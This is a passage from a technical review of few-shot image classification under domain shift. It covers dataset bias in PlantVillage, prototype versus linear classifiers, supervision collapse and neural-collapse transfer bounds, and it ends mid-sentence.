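CropDiseases comes from PlantVillage, a public collection whose makers photographed single leaves on a grey or black background, outdoors and with one camera. Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, reduced every photograph to eight pixels, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides. These pixels contain no information about disease, but a standard classifier trained on them identified 49.0% of test images correctly among 38 classes, compared with 2.6% for guessing. Noyan attributes this to differences between classes in the lighting and other conditions when the photographs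 were taken.

Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection*, found a smaller role for the background. Their network identified 15 PlantVillage classes with 98.97% accuracy on whole images, 96.62% on leaves alone and 23.58% on backgrounds alone, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But they had first trained it on leaves with blank or random backgrounds so that it wouldn't rely on the background. Their result therefore shows that the leaf is enough to identify the class, but is little evidence of how much a network would use the background without such training. Cut-out leaves also keep some traces of the camera and lighting. In Noyan's tests, the blurriness of the leaf alone predicted the class with 10.0% accuracy.

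The choice of classes also makes CropDiseases easier. Each of its 38 classes pairs a crop with a disease or with good health, and ten of them are tomato leaves. Two classes drawn at random belong to different crops nine times out of ten, so the classifier can often succeed by recognising the plant. Neither PlantVillage study used few-shot tasks or an untrained encoder, so we can only guess how much each of these factors contributed to the 69.68%.

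### The embedding or the nearest-mean rule

A ProtoNet could lose accuracy in these domains because its embeddings are poor or because class means are a poor way to use them. Guo and colleagues ran a comparison that helps separate these two causes. They fine-tuned the conventionally trained encoder on each support set and compared two classifiers. One was linear, and the other assigned each query to the class whose mean embedding had the highest cosine similarity to it. Accuracies are in percent.

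| Dataset | Linear, 5 shots | Nearest mean, 5 shots | Linear, 50 shots | Nearest mean, 50 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CropDiseases | 89.25 | 87.61 | 97.68 | 94.77 |
| EuroSAT | 79.08 | 82.21 | 91.34 | 88.24 |
| ISIC2018 | 48.11 | 47.16 | 66.48 | 61.57 |
| ChestX | 25.97 | 26.31 | 35.49 | 34.68 |

(The paper gives two results for linear fine-tuning on EuroSAT at 50 shots, 90.89% and 91.34%. The average in the earlier table uses the first.)

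With five examples per class, a nearest-mean classifier on the fine-tuned embeddings did as well as the linear classifier, averaging 60.8% against 60.6%, and did 3.1 points better on EuroSAT. ProtoNet uses the same kind of rule but averaged only 54.2%. This suggests that most of its deficit at low shot comes from its embedding, not the nearest-mean rule.

With 50 examples, the nearest-mean rule was less accurate than the linear classifier on every dataset, by 3.1 points on EuroSAT and 4.9 on skin lesions. It averaged 69.8%, compared with 72.7% for the linear classifier and 63.2% for ProtoNet. Most of ProtoNet's deficit still seems to come from the embedding, but about three points are now associated with the choice of classifier.

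Guo and colleagues suggest that a single mean describes a class less well as the number of examples grows. Suppose one class forms two tight clusters at (0, 0) and (0, 10), and another forms a single cluster at (1, 0). The first class's prototype is its mean, (0, 5), where it has no members. A query at (0, 0) is at squared distance 25 from that prototype and 1 from the other class's, so the prototype classifier mislabels it. More examples only bring the estimated prototype closer to (0, 5). A linear classifier with enough examples can learn to put its boundary halfway between 0 and 1 on the first coordinate, which classifies every query correctly.

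A class that forms one long, narrow cluster can cause errors similar to those from a class with several clusters, because the mean contains no information about the direction in which the class spreads. Like the prototype classifier, the linear classifier has only flat boundaries, so its advantage must come from their better placement.

A more serious complication is that the nearest-mean rule uses cosine similarity, while ProtoNet uses squared Euclidean distance. Guo and colleagues also tested a cosine classifier that, like Baseline++, learns its class vectors and doesn't have to use the class means. It averaged 70.0% at 50 shots, almost the same as the nearest-mean rule, so some of the three-point loss may come from cosine similarity rather than averaging.

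Other results from the benchmark support the single-mean explanation without this complication. ProtoNet and MetaOptNet both train their encoders in episodes and keep them frozen at test time. ProtoNet, which uses Euclidean distance, was more accurate on all four datasets at 5 shots, but MetaOptNet, which uses a linear classifier, was more accurate on all four at 50, though only slightly on X-rays. ProtoNet's average accuracy rose by 1.1 points between 20 and 50 shots, while the frozen pretrained encoder with a linear classifier gained 3.6. The formula for the prototype's error roughly predicts ProtoNet's small gain. When classes have equal covariance, going from 20 to 50 examples reduces the variance of the difference between a query and a prototype by only 3%, so ProtoNet gains little from a better estimate of the mean.

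The fine-tuning is also a confound, because it adapts the embeddings to the target classes and may pull the examples of each class together, which would favor class means. The 5-shot result therefore shows that a nearest-mean rule can work well on adapted embeddings, but not how well it works on frozen ones. In Nakamura and Harada's bird tests with a frozen encoder, class means were almost three points less accurate than a fitted linear classifier. The rule may therefore be less accurate than a fitted classifier on frozen embeddings, even with five examples per class.

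### Distance from the source and difficulty of the task

Guo and colleagues found that accuracy generally falls as the images become less like ImageNet. But X-rays may be hard to classify even for an encoder trained on them, in which case the low accuracy is partly due to the task itself. ProtoNet's results also give reason to doubt that similarity to ImageNet alone explains accuracy. It scored 62% on ordinary photographs of birds with a larger encoder, but 73% on satellite images with a smaller one.

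In *Understanding Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning Based on Domain Similarity and Few-Shot Difficulty*, Oh, Kim and colleagues measured the two properties separately. For similarity, they computed the mean embedding of every source and target class with a large ImageNet encoder. They then used the Earth Mover's Distance, which treats each source class as a pile of earth and each target class as a hole, with sizes proportional to their numbers of images. The distance is how far the earth travels on average when the holes are filled with as little total movement as possible. The similarity is exp(−0.01D), where D is this distance.

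To measure difficulty, they trained an encoder on a fifth of the target dataset, with labels, and tested it on 5-way tasks drawn from the rest. An accuracy of A percent gives a difficulty of exp(−0.01A), which does not depend on the source domain.

The next table ranks eight datasets on both measures. The last two columns give the 5-shot accuracy, in percent, of a linear classifier on a frozen ResNet-18 encoder. One column uses an encoder trained on ImageNet with labels. The other uses an encoder trained only on a fifth of the target images, without labels, using SimCLR, which teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same image.

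| Dataset | Similarity to ImageNet (1 = most similar) | Ease (1 = easiest) | ImageNet encoder | Target-image encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 1 | 3 | 79.22 | 80.43 |
| CUB (birds) | 2 | 6 | 83.93 | 47.36 |
| Cars | 3 | 5 | 66.38 | 44.55 |
| Plantae (plants) | 4 | 4 | 63.21 | 60.07 |
| EuroSAT | 5 | 2 | 84.73 | 94.12 |
| CropDiseases | 6 | 1 | 92.81 | 97.46 |
| ISIC2018 | 7 | 7 | 44.10 | 47.85 |
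| ChestX | 8 | 8 | 25.51 | 25.26 |

Similarity to ImageNet alone predicts the ImageNet encoder's accuracy poorly. The encoder did best on CropDiseases, the sixth most similar dataset, and did much better on satellite images than on cars. The difficulty of each dataset predicts accuracy better. Without the bird dataset, ranking the datasets from easiest to hardest gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest accuracy, except that cars and plants swap places. The birds are a special case because ImageNet contains dozens of bird classes.

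The four datasets in BSCD-FSL alone cannot separate the two explanations, because Guo and colleagues' order of decreasing similarity to ImageNet, from leaves to X-rays, also runs from the easiest dataset to the hardest. The order of similarity is itself uncertain. EuroSAT is slightly closer to ImageNet than CropDiseases is by the Earth Mover's Distance, and leaves photographed flat against a plain background may not have much more perspective than fields seen from above.

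The difficulty measure has weaknesses too. Oh and colleagues describe the accuracy behind it as an empirical upper bound, but with ResNet-18 it was only 64% on the CUB bird dataset, about 20 points below the ImageNet encoder's accuracy. The encoder used for the measure trained on a fifth of CUB, fewer than 2,400 images, so a dataset can look difficult because it is small. This encoder also trained on the same classes that appeared in the test, which removes the problem of new classes along with the domain shift.

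Even so, the measure gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost in the shift. ResNet-10 scored 91.5% on CropDiseases after conventional training on miniImageNet and 99.0% after training on labelled target images. The corresponding scores were 82.7% and 95.4% on EuroSAT, 41.8% and 56.9% on skin lesions, and 26.3% and 36.6% on X-rays. Training on X-rays therefore closed only about 10 of the 74 points between the miniImageNet score and 100%, so most of that gap has little to do with the use of everyday photographs. One reason for it may be that a program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and another is that a single X-ray can show several diseases.

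Distance from the source domain still affects accuracy after allowing for the difficulty of each task. With the 20% expected from guessing subtracted from both scores, the miniImageNet encoder's accuracy was 91% of the target-trained encoder's on leaves, 83% on satellite images, 59% on skin lesions and 38% on X-rays. This matches the order of distance that Guo and colleagues proposed. Their criteria seem to be a better guide to how much source training helps than to raw accuracy.

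Newer encoders have not changed results on X-rays much. Zhao and colleagues adapted CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions, to the support set of each task. With five examples per class, their best version reached 96.88% on CropDiseases but only 25.79% on ChestX, which is about what the fine-tuned ResNet-10 achieved in 2020. Skin lesions also remain hard for class means. Karania and Maul got only about 39% with plain Euclidean prototypes on a later edition of the ISIC data. Training on target images can help a little more. Oh and colleagues reached 30.20% on ChestX by training first on ImageNet and then on ImageNet and unlabelled X-rays together.

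The satellite images give the clearest evidence that the embedding itself was the problem. An encoder trained on only 5,400 unlabelled satellite images scored 94.12%, over nine points more than one trained on more than 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs. Both used a linear classifier and the same number of labelled target examples. The images must therefore contain land-use information that the ImageNet encoder either discards or represents in a form that a linear classifier cannot use well with five examples per class.

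## Information lost in training: the nearest-neighbour test on Meta-Dataset

Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman (2020), in *CrossTransformers*, argue that encoders trained on class labels discard information that would help distinguish new classes, a problem they call supervision collapse. Training rewards a network only for separating the source classes, so the embedding can lose other details. For example, ImageNet puts all commercial aircraft in one class, so its labels don't reward an encoder for recording whether the engines are under the wings or at the tail. That detail matters when the new classes are models of aircraft.

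### The gap between known and new classes

The evidence comes from Meta-Dataset, a benchmark that combines ten image collections. In the version used here, the encoder trains on 712 ImageNet classes. Validation uses another 158 ImageNet classes, and testing uses a further 130 plus the other nine datasets, which range from birds to handwritten characters. Each test task has 5 to 50 classes, 50 to 500 labelled images in total, and ten queries per class. The classes in a task are often similar, such as different musical instruments, so these accuracies are not comparable with those on 5-way tasks.

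On held-out ImageNet classes, ProtoNet classifies about 50% of queries correctly, where guessing would get about 5%. Doersch and colleagues compared their own ProtoNet with a conventional classifier on the validation classes. Their ProtoNet scored 46.4%. The conventional classifier, a ResNet-34 trained on all of ImageNet, including these classes, scored 84.2% on new images when choosing only among the classes in the task.

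All these images come from ImageNet, so a change in the kind of image cannot explain the gap. Lost information may not explain all of it either, because the conventional classifier trained on about 1,300 labelled images per class, whereas ProtoNet had only the support set.

### What the nearest neighbours were

Doersch and colleagues looked for the lost information by examining which images lie close together in the embedding space. They took 130 images from each of the 842 training and test classes, about 109,000 in all. They then found the nine nearest neighbours, by Euclidean distance, of each of 1,000 query images from the test classes.

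Only 5% of the neighbours belonged to the query's own class. That is about 40 times the rate for random retrieval, so the embedding contained some useful information, but only 34.1% of queries had at least one neighbour of the right class. In 55.3% of cases, at least two of the nine neighbours came from the same training class, which would happen less than 4% of the time by chance. The neighbours of a knot included several gila monsters, and those of a bassoon were letter openers and pens. The neighbours of one screw included buckeyes, some photographed singly and others in a pile. Doersch and colleagues suggest that the network learns patterns that identify a training class and then gives them too much weight in unfamiliar images.

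The standard ProtoNet was unsuitable for this test because even its training images had almost random neighbours. Each of its training tasks contained only similar classes, so it never had to separate beetles from cars, and it could give a Volkswagen Beetle and an insect the same embedding without being penalised in training. Batch normalisation also made each embedding depend on the other images in the batch. Doersch and colleagues therefore trained a new version on mixed classes and replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation, which processes each image separately. Training images then had good neighbours, but test images still had poor ones. This difference may overstate the effect of new classes, because the network had already trained on the training images themselves.

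### Why the loss rewards discarding detail

The ProtoNet loss for a query of class y can be rewritten as

log(1 + Σ exp(d_y − dⱼ)),

where the sum runs over the other classes j in the episode. Suppose that some coordinates of the embedding, s, separate the source classes, and others, t, record a detail that varies in the same way within every class, such as the camera angle. The effect of t on the loss follows in four steps:

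1. Squared Euclidean distance adds up over coordinates, so d_y − dⱼ is the sum of a part from s and a part from t. The part from t is ‖t − t_y‖² − ‖t − tⱼ‖², where t_y and tⱼ are the detail coordinates of the two prototypes.
2. The detail is unrelated to the class, so this part averages zero. In a single episode it usually isn't zero, because the few support images of one class happen to show different camera angles from those of another.
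3. The loss curves upwards, so a random increase in d_y − dⱼ costs more than an equal decrease saves. With two classes and a difference of −2 from s alone, the loss is 0.127. If t adds 2 half the time and subtracts 2 the other half, the loss is 0.693 or 0.018, which averages 0.356.
4. Shrinking t to zero removes this extra loss.

Training therefore rewards the encoder for discarding details that vary within a source class, most strongly when there are few support images. In the extreme case, known as neural collapse, each training class shrinks to a single point. The encoder still has to keep a detail that varies within some source classes if it separates others.

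If two images have the same embedding, no classifier that receives only embeddings can tell them apart, whatever distance it uses and however many support examples it gets. The images still contain the difference, so changing the encoder can recover it. In the original Meta-Dataset results, which Doersch and colleagues reproduce, fine-tuning scored 68.69% on aircraft models, compared with 53.10% for ProtoNet, and 66.79% on traffic signs, compared with 47.12%. On birds, which make up 20 of the ImageNet training classes, fine-tuning scored 11 points lower than ProtoNet.

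The retrieval test cannot show whether a detail is completely gone. The detail could survive as a small difference between embeddings that Euclidean distance underweights but another distance might still use. *Rethinking Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* (2022) describes the effect more weakly, as a distortion of dimensions that new classes may need.

### Making each image its own class

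If labels cause the collapse, training that requires within-class detail should reduce it. Doersch and colleagues tested this with SimCLR, which trains a model to match altered copies of the same image and which Oh and colleagues used on satellite pictures. They turned half the training episodes into SimCLR episodes, in which each support image is its own class. They cropped each image and changed its colours at random, then altered the same images in other ways to make queries. The model had to match each query to the image it came from. Because two images of airliners now belong to different classes, the encoder has to learn features that distinguish them.

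The table's first two columns of figures give the percentage accuracy of the same ResNet-34 ProtoNet with and without these episodes. Both versions computed their batch normalisation statistics from the test support set. The last column gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when both used averages stored during training instead.

| Test dataset | Without SimCLR episodes | With SimCLR episodes | Change with stored averages |
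|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet classes | 52.51 | 53.69 | −2.0 |
| Omniglot (characters) | 49.87 | 68.50 | +8.0 |
| Aircraft | 56.47 | 58.04 | +2.8 |
| CUB (birds) | 72.81 | 74.07 | −10.8 |
| Textures | 68.45 | 68.76 | −5.8 |
| Quick Draw (doodles) | 51.41 | 53.30 | +3.3 |
| Fungi | 42.16 | 40.73 | −4.2 |
| Flowers | 87.92 | 86.96 | +1.4 |
| Traffic signs | 54.40 | 58.11 | +4.2 |
| COCO (objects in cluttered scenes) | 40.60 | 41.70 | −1.4 |

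The results partly fit the idea that training discards information. Omniglot, which looks least like ImageNet, gained 18.6 points with SimCLR episodes, and traffic signs gained 3.7. Applying the same cropping and colour changes to ordinary episodes raised Omniglot by only 1.9 points and lowered birds by 10, so those changes were not the cause. But the Omniglot baseline was unusually low. A plain ProtoNet with a smaller network and stored averages reached 59.27% on Omniglot, only about nine points below the version with SimCLR episodes.

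The benefit also depends on batch normalisation: when it used stored averages instead of statistics from the current batch, the new episodes lowered accuracy on five of the ten datasets. Doersch and colleagues suggest that the network may have used the batch statistics to distinguish the two kinds of episode, which stored averages would prevent. That explanation is a guess, but this dependence makes the experiment a less clean test of supervision collapse.

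SimCLR episodes raised few-shot accuracy on held-out ImageNet classes by only 1.2 points, which is surprisingly small given the retrieval results on the same classes. The share of queries with at least one neighbour of the right class rose from 34.1% to 48.8%, and the share with two or more neighbours from one training class fell from 55.3% to 43.3%.

One reason may be that a few-shot task doesn't include the training images as possible matches. A screw embedded among buckeyes can still be closest to the screw prototype, and it causes an error only if another class in the task is embedded in the same place. The retrieval test therefore detects misplaced embeddings better than it predicts accuracy. The small gain also suggests that much of the gap between 50% and 84% has other causes, or that these episodes recover only a small part of the missing information.

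### Comparing parts instead of whole images

The second remedy changes how the classifier compares images. A normal encoder divides an image into a grid, computes a vector for each position, and averages these vectors into one embedding. This loses their locations, and a small feature such as an engine has little influence on the average. Doersch and colleagues' CrossTransformer keeps the grid, which has 14 × 14 = 196 positions, and compares corresponding parts:

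1. Two trained linear maps turn the vector at each position into a key, used to find matching parts, and a value, used to compare them. Both have 128 numbers.
2. For position p in the query, the program takes the inner product of its key with the key at every position in every support image of class c. Five support images provide 980 positions.
3. It divides these scores by √128 and turns them into weights with a softmax. Similar parts get large weights.
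4. The weighted average of the support values is t_p, a prototype for that part of the query.
5. If w_p is the query's own value at position p, the distance to class c is the average of ‖t_p − w_p‖² over all 196 positions. The nearest class wins.

An aircraft's tail can therefore match tails in the support images even if they appear elsewhere in the picture. If all the weights in step 3 were equal, t_p would be the same mean vector c at every position, and the distance would be

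‖c − w̄‖² + the average of ‖w_p − w̄‖²,

where w̄ is the query's mean value. The second term is the same for every class, so the classifier would reduce to an ordinary ProtoNet on the averaged values. The alignment of parts is what makes it different.

The next table compares accuracies in percent, with stored averages for both ProtoNet and the CrossTransformer. The last column is a simpler method that Doersch and colleagues include for comparison. It uses a conventionally trained encoder, keeps it frozen, and fits a logistic-regression classifier to each support set. (Quick Draw uses an easier set of test classes here than in the previous table.)

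| Test dataset | ProtoNet | CrossTransformer | CrossTransformer with SimCLR episodes | Conventional encoder, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet classes | 51.66 | 61.94 | 63.79 | 60.14 |
| Omniglot | 57.22 | 76.52 | 80.83 | 64.92 |
| Aircraft | 51.63 | 79.65 | 82.05 | 63.12 |
| CUB | 71.73 | 84.06 | 82.01 | 77.69 |
| Textures | 69.72 | 76.26 | 75.76 | 78.59 |
| Quick Draw | 53.81 | 65.67 | 68.84 | 62.48 |
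| Fungi | 42.07 | 52.53 | 52.01 | 47.12 |
| Flowers | 87.29 | 94.11 | 94.62 | 91.60 |
| Traffic signs | 47.45 | 70.47 | 75.01 | 77.51 |
| COCO | 44.38 | 53.51 | 52.76 | 57.00 |

The CrossTransformer scored higher than ProtoNet on every dataset. It gained most on aircraft (28.0 points) and traffic signs (23.0), where many test classes correspond to few training classes. Supervision collapse should cause large losses in such cases. But these gains don't show that labels caused ProtoNet's losses, because the CrossTransformer in the second column also trained only on labelled classes. It may do better because it keeps small features and their locations. With a coarser 7 × 7 grid it scored 70.90% on aircraft, so the finer grid accounts for about nine of the 28 points.

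The logistic-regression results are stronger evidence against blaming labels alone. The encoder used there also trained on ImageNet labels and reduced each image to one vector, yet its accuracy on traffic signs was 30 points higher than ProtoNet's. Training on labels evidently doesn't make an encoder discard everything that distinguishes the signs. ProtoNet must lose some accuracy because it trains in episodes or because it uses class means.

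Part alignment is less useful when images have no clear parts. On textures, the CrossTransformer trailed logistic regression by 2.3 points. It trailed by 3.5 points on COCO, where Doersch and colleagues point out that many classes overlap with ImageNet training classes, so recognising a familiar class may help more than comparing details. Adding a logistic-regression classifier on whole-image embeddings to their best version raised accuracy on textures from 75.57% to 80.29% but lowered it on traffic signs from 82.65% to 75.25%. The alignment also failed on some images, for example by matching the wrong parts of two swings with high confidence.

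### The retrieval test on other encoders

Majumder, Ravichandran and colleagues (2021) repeated the retrieval test in *Supervised Momentum Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Classification*, using a method that combines labels and self-supervision. The method uses contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of matching images together and pushes others apart. It treats both two altered copies of one image and two images of the same class as matches. At least two neighbours came from one training class in 39% of cases, compared with 55.3% for ProtoNet, and 60% of queries had a neighbour of their own class, compared with 34.1% for ProtoNet.

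Majumder and colleagues took the ProtoNet figures from the 2020 paper and used a smaller network, so this is not an exact replication. The cause of the improvement is also uncertain, because their method compares each image with up to 16,384 stored embeddings from many classes, whereas an episode contains only a few classes. This broader comparison, which they consider important for good features, could improve the neighbours even without self-supervision.

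Nassar, Hayat and colleagues (2022), in *LAVA*, ran a related test on 1,000 pieces of clip art, using encoders trained on ImageNet photographs. They counted how many of each piece's ten nearest neighbours were ImageNet photographs rather than clip art. The share was 25% for an encoder trained with labels and 21.7% for one trained with DINO, a self-supervised method. This measure counts both mistakes and potentially useful matches as collapse. A clip-art Mona Lisa landed near book jackets, which is a mistake, but a clip-art hamburger landed near photographs of cheeseburgers, which could help a classifier.

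DINO's slightly better neighbours did not bring better accuracy. With two labelled images per class, a nearest-neighbour classifier scored 22.49% on clip art with the label-trained encoder and 15.19% with DINO. About 23% of the classes also occur in ImageNet, which favours the label-trained encoder. Training DINO on the clip art, without labels, raised its accuracy to 40.35%. As with the satellite images, training on target images made far more difference than removing labels from the source data.

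### Whether self-supervised encoders keep the detail

*A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) measures how much variation remains within a class after training with a two-part loss. The label-based part pulls together images of the same class, and the self-supervised part pulls together only copies of the same image. The paper proves that the label-based part alone is lowest when every class shrinks to a point, and that the self-supervised part prevents this only if it has enough weight. The weight needed depends on the temperature, a number by which the loss divides all similarities. With ten classes and many images per class, the self-supervised part needs about 55% of the weight at a temperature of 0.5, but almost none at the usual 0.1.

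They also trained ResNet-50 encoders on a hundred ImageNet classes with different mixtures of the two parts. The table shows three of them, with 5-way 5-shot accuracy in percent. The average covers aircraft, birds, flowers, textures and a set of small photographs. On the scale used for the variance, the within-class and between-class spreads add up to at most 1.

| Weight of the self-supervised part | Variance within classes | Average accuracy | Aircraft accuracy |
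|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (labels only) | 0.014 | 68.48 | 45.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 68.99 | 44.21 |
| 1 (no labels) | 0.830 | 61.82 | 39.96 |

The encoder trained only with labels had almost no variation within classes, yet its average accuracy was only half a point below the best. On aircraft, where supervision collapse should do the most harm, it was the most accurate encoder. One likely explanation is that Lee and colleagues measured the variance at the output of a small extra network, which they removed before the few-shot tests. Classes can collapse at that output while the layer below keeps more detail. A standard ProtoNet has no extra network, so its loss acts directly on the embeddings used at test time. Lee and colleagues also trained a new classifier for each task instead of using class means.

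Encoders trained without labels generally keep variation within classes. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, trained four kinds of these encoders on miniImageNet and compared the total spread within classes with the spread along the line between two class means. The spread along that line, divided by the squared distance between the means, fell from roughly 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.13 during training, while the total spread fell much less. Most of the remaining variation therefore lay in directions that don't affect which true class mean is nearest.

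This variation still adds to the error of the prototypes when examples are few. Luthra and colleagues' bound on the error rate includes a term for this effect, which shrinks as support examples are added. An encoder can keep details for future tasks, but they make its prototypes noisier. In a further experiment with artificial images, the directions that separated colours, backgrounds, shapes and sizes became nearly perpendicular, so a single embedding could represent all four properties with little interference. Neither this experiment nor the earlier one involved a new domain.

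Tests on real images also find fine detail in self-supervised features. In *Clustering Properties of Self-Supervised Learning* (2025), the bird and horse classes of CIFAR-10 each formed several clusters, which partly reflected colour. In *DINOv3* (2025), a linear classifier on the frozen features of a large self-supervised encoder identified plant and animal species with 89.8% accuracy. That classifier had a large labelled training set, so the result shows that the features contain information about species, but not that class means computed from a few examples could distinguish them.

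Training without labels doesn't guarantee that a network keeps the information a new task needs. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a self-supervised model for graph data whose embeddings varied between hidden categories but were constant within each one. The standard checks for collapse missed this because the embeddings as a whole still varied.

The source images matter too. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations* (2026), self-supervised training on ImageNet left different plant species mixed together in the embedding space, and training on images from the target domain improved few-shot recognition. *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation* (2026) also found that training on images of embryos worked best. Among encoders pretrained only on ImageNet and then fine-tuned with few labels, the self-supervised one reached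 58.8% and the label-trained one reached 27.1%. A network trained from scratch reached 45.7%. Some of the label-trained runs failed to converge, so unstable fine-tuning may explain as much of the difference between the two pretrained encoders as lost information does.

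## Where new classes fall when source classes are tightly clustered

Nearest-prototype classification works best when each class forms a compact cluster far from the others. Ordinary classifier training arranges the source classes this way, often to an extreme degree. There is a mathematical argument that new classes should also be arranged this way to some extent, but it depends on where those classes come from.

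Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers long after these had stopped making mistakes on their training images. They used seven datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and three network designs, and trained 480 networks in all. As training went on, they observed four changes, which together they call neural collapse:

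- The embeddings of each class shrink towards the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the average of all of them, become equally long and equally far apart, a shape called a simplex.
- The weight vectors of the final linear layer line up with the class means.
- The network's decisions come to match the nearest-mean rule.

A network that nobody trained to compare distances therefore ends up as a nearest-prototype classifier for its own classes.

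In the simplex, the C class vectors have length one and add up to zero, with the same angle θ between any two. The squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)cos θ, and since this is zero, cos θ = −1/(C − 1). No larger common angle is possible, because a squared length cannot be negative. For three classes the angle is 120 degrees. For the 64 training classes of miniImageNet it is about 91 degrees, so the vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other.

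These measurements all come from training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that the spread never became negligible on test images of the same classes. Larger training sets reduced the spread on test images but left a larger spread on the training images when training stopped. Tight clustering of training images is therefore a poor predictor of how tightly even new images of the same classes will cluster.

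### The ratio of spread to distance

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, measure how tightly two classes cluster with the ratio

V = (v₁ + v₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²).

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the class means, and v₁ and v₂ are the total variances, meaning the average squared distances of the embeddings from their class mean. If the variances are 4 and 6 and the means are 10 apart, V is 10/200 = 0.05. If the means are 2 apart, V is 10/8 = 1.25. Doubling every embedding doesn't change V, because the variances and the squared distance between the means both quadruple.

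A small ratio V guarantees few errors when the classifier knows the class means exactly. Suppose two classes both have variance v and their means are a distance D apart, so V = v/D². A query closer to the wrong mean must be at least D/2 from its own class's mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of this is at most v/(D/2)² = 4v/D² = 4V. A ratio of 0.05 therefore limits the error rate to 20%, whatever the shape of the class distributions.

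For k new classes with n labelled examples each, Galanti and colleagues prove that the expected error of the nearest-mean classifier is at most

16(k − 1)(1 + 1/n)V.

They reach a guarantee for new classes in three steps:

1. If V is small on the training images of the source classes, it is also small on new images of those classes, provided that there are enough training images.
2. If V is small on average over many source classes, it is also small on average over new classes.
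3. If V is small for the new classes, the bound above keeps the few-shot error low.

The step to new classes treats each class as a single data point. An encoder trained on many classes should handle another class, just as a classifier trained on many images can handle another image of the same sort. The extra error terms in this step shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of source classes.

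Galanti, György and Hutter describe a weakness in their original proof in a follow-up paper, *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022). If there are infinitely many possible classes and the embeddings stay within a limited region, some pairs of class means must lie arbitrarily close together, so the average of V can be infinite even though the classifier rarely errs. The new proof works directly with the error rate instead of averaging V over new classes. One of its terms grows with the square of the number of labelled examples, although more examples ought to help. Galanti, György and Hutter think this is probably a product of the proof technique, and they describe the bounds as typically loose.

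The 2021 bound is also loose. For 5-way 5-shot tasks it is 76.8V, and guessing gives an error of 80%, so the bound is informative only when V is below about 0.01. V can be far higher for real target classes. Karania and Maul's measurements of how far 1-shot prototypes lie from their classes imply values of V of roughly 0.5 for birds, 0.9 for satellite images and 4 for skin lesions, all with the same frozen encoder.

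The bound is loose partly because V also counts variance in directions that don't affect which mean is nearest. Suppose two means are 10 apart and each class has variance 1 along the line between them and 99 in the directions perpendicular to it. Then V is 1, and Chebyshev's inequality gives a useless limit of 400% on the error. Let Ṽ be the variance along the line divided by the squared distance, which is 0.01 here. The error with known means is then at most 4Ṽ/(1 + 4Ṽ), or 3.8%. Luthra and colleagues built a few-shot bound on Ṽ and proved that no bound using only the variance can replace the factor 4 with a smaller one. In two-class tasks from miniImageNet with moderate numbers of examples, their bound fell below the 50% error of guessing, while an earlier bound of the same type did not.

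Galanti and colleagues also tested their argument in experiments. They trained networks on 5 to 60 classes at a time, drawn from miniImageNet and three other datasets, and measured V on classes from the same dataset that they had held out. With more source classes, V fell on the held-out classes and 5-shot accuracy rose, as the theory predicts. (The few-shot classifier in these tests was a regularised linear one, not the nearest-mean rule.)

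But lower V on the source classes tended to go with lower accuracy on new classes. Networks with fewer source classes had an easier task and clustered those classes more tightly, yet they did worse on new ones. Across these networks, the number of source classes predicted accuracy on new classes better than the tightness of the source clusters did. The ratio was also usually much larger on held-out classes than on source classes, except with handwritten characters.

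### What the bound assumes

Generalizing from source classes to new ones requires both to be independent draws from the same population of classes. Sixty randomly chosen classes of everyday objects are then evidence about the sixty-first, much as a poll of randomly chosen voters is evidence about the rest. This framework allows training and test classes that do not overlap, because it treats each class, rather than each task, as a random draw. Setlur and colleagues considered this lack of overlap a breach of the usual assumption about tasks.

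Domain shift breaks the requirement. Let e be an encoder's error rate on a pair of new classes, a number between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the source and target populations give to any set of class pairs. Then

average of e over target pairs ≤ average of e over source pairs + δ.

If the two populations are the same, δ is zero and a guarantee for one holds for the other. If no class belongs to both, as with everyday objects and lung diseases, δ is 1. The right-hand side is then at least 1, so any error rate satisfies the inequality.

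Tight source clusters do not guarantee that a classifier stays accurate in a new domain. An encoder may give every photograph class a variance of 1 and keep the means 10 apart, so that V is 0.01, but give X-ray classes a variance of 1 with means only 0.5 apart, so that V is 4. The proof still holds for further classes of photographs, but it does not cover the X-rays, and training on more photographs of the same kind does not change that. Accuracy need not fall in a new domain, since the target classes may differ in colours or textures that the encoder already separates.

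Hui and colleagues give an example in which the images stay the same and only the classes change. Suppose a network learns to separate animals from objects in a collection with five kinds of each, and its embeddings collapse completely, so that every image lands on one of two points. A classifier that uses these embeddings to name the ten kinds can do no better than label every animal as one kind of animal and every object as one kind of object, which gives it 20% accuracy.

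They also ran a milder version of this experiment, training one network to separate odd from even handwritten digits and another to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. They saved the weights at various points during training and used them as starting points for learning the individual digits, or the individual kinds of animal and vehicle. The more collapsed the starting network was, the lower its final accuracy. Collapse grows with training time, so other effects of long training may have contributed. Each network also started with only two source classes, while real encoders usually train on many more.

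### Tighter source classes, weaker transfer

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, kept the source classes fixed and varied how tightly each class clustered. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine losses, eight networks per loss. They then froze each encoder and trained new classifiers on its embeddings of eight other image datasets.

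They measured class separation as

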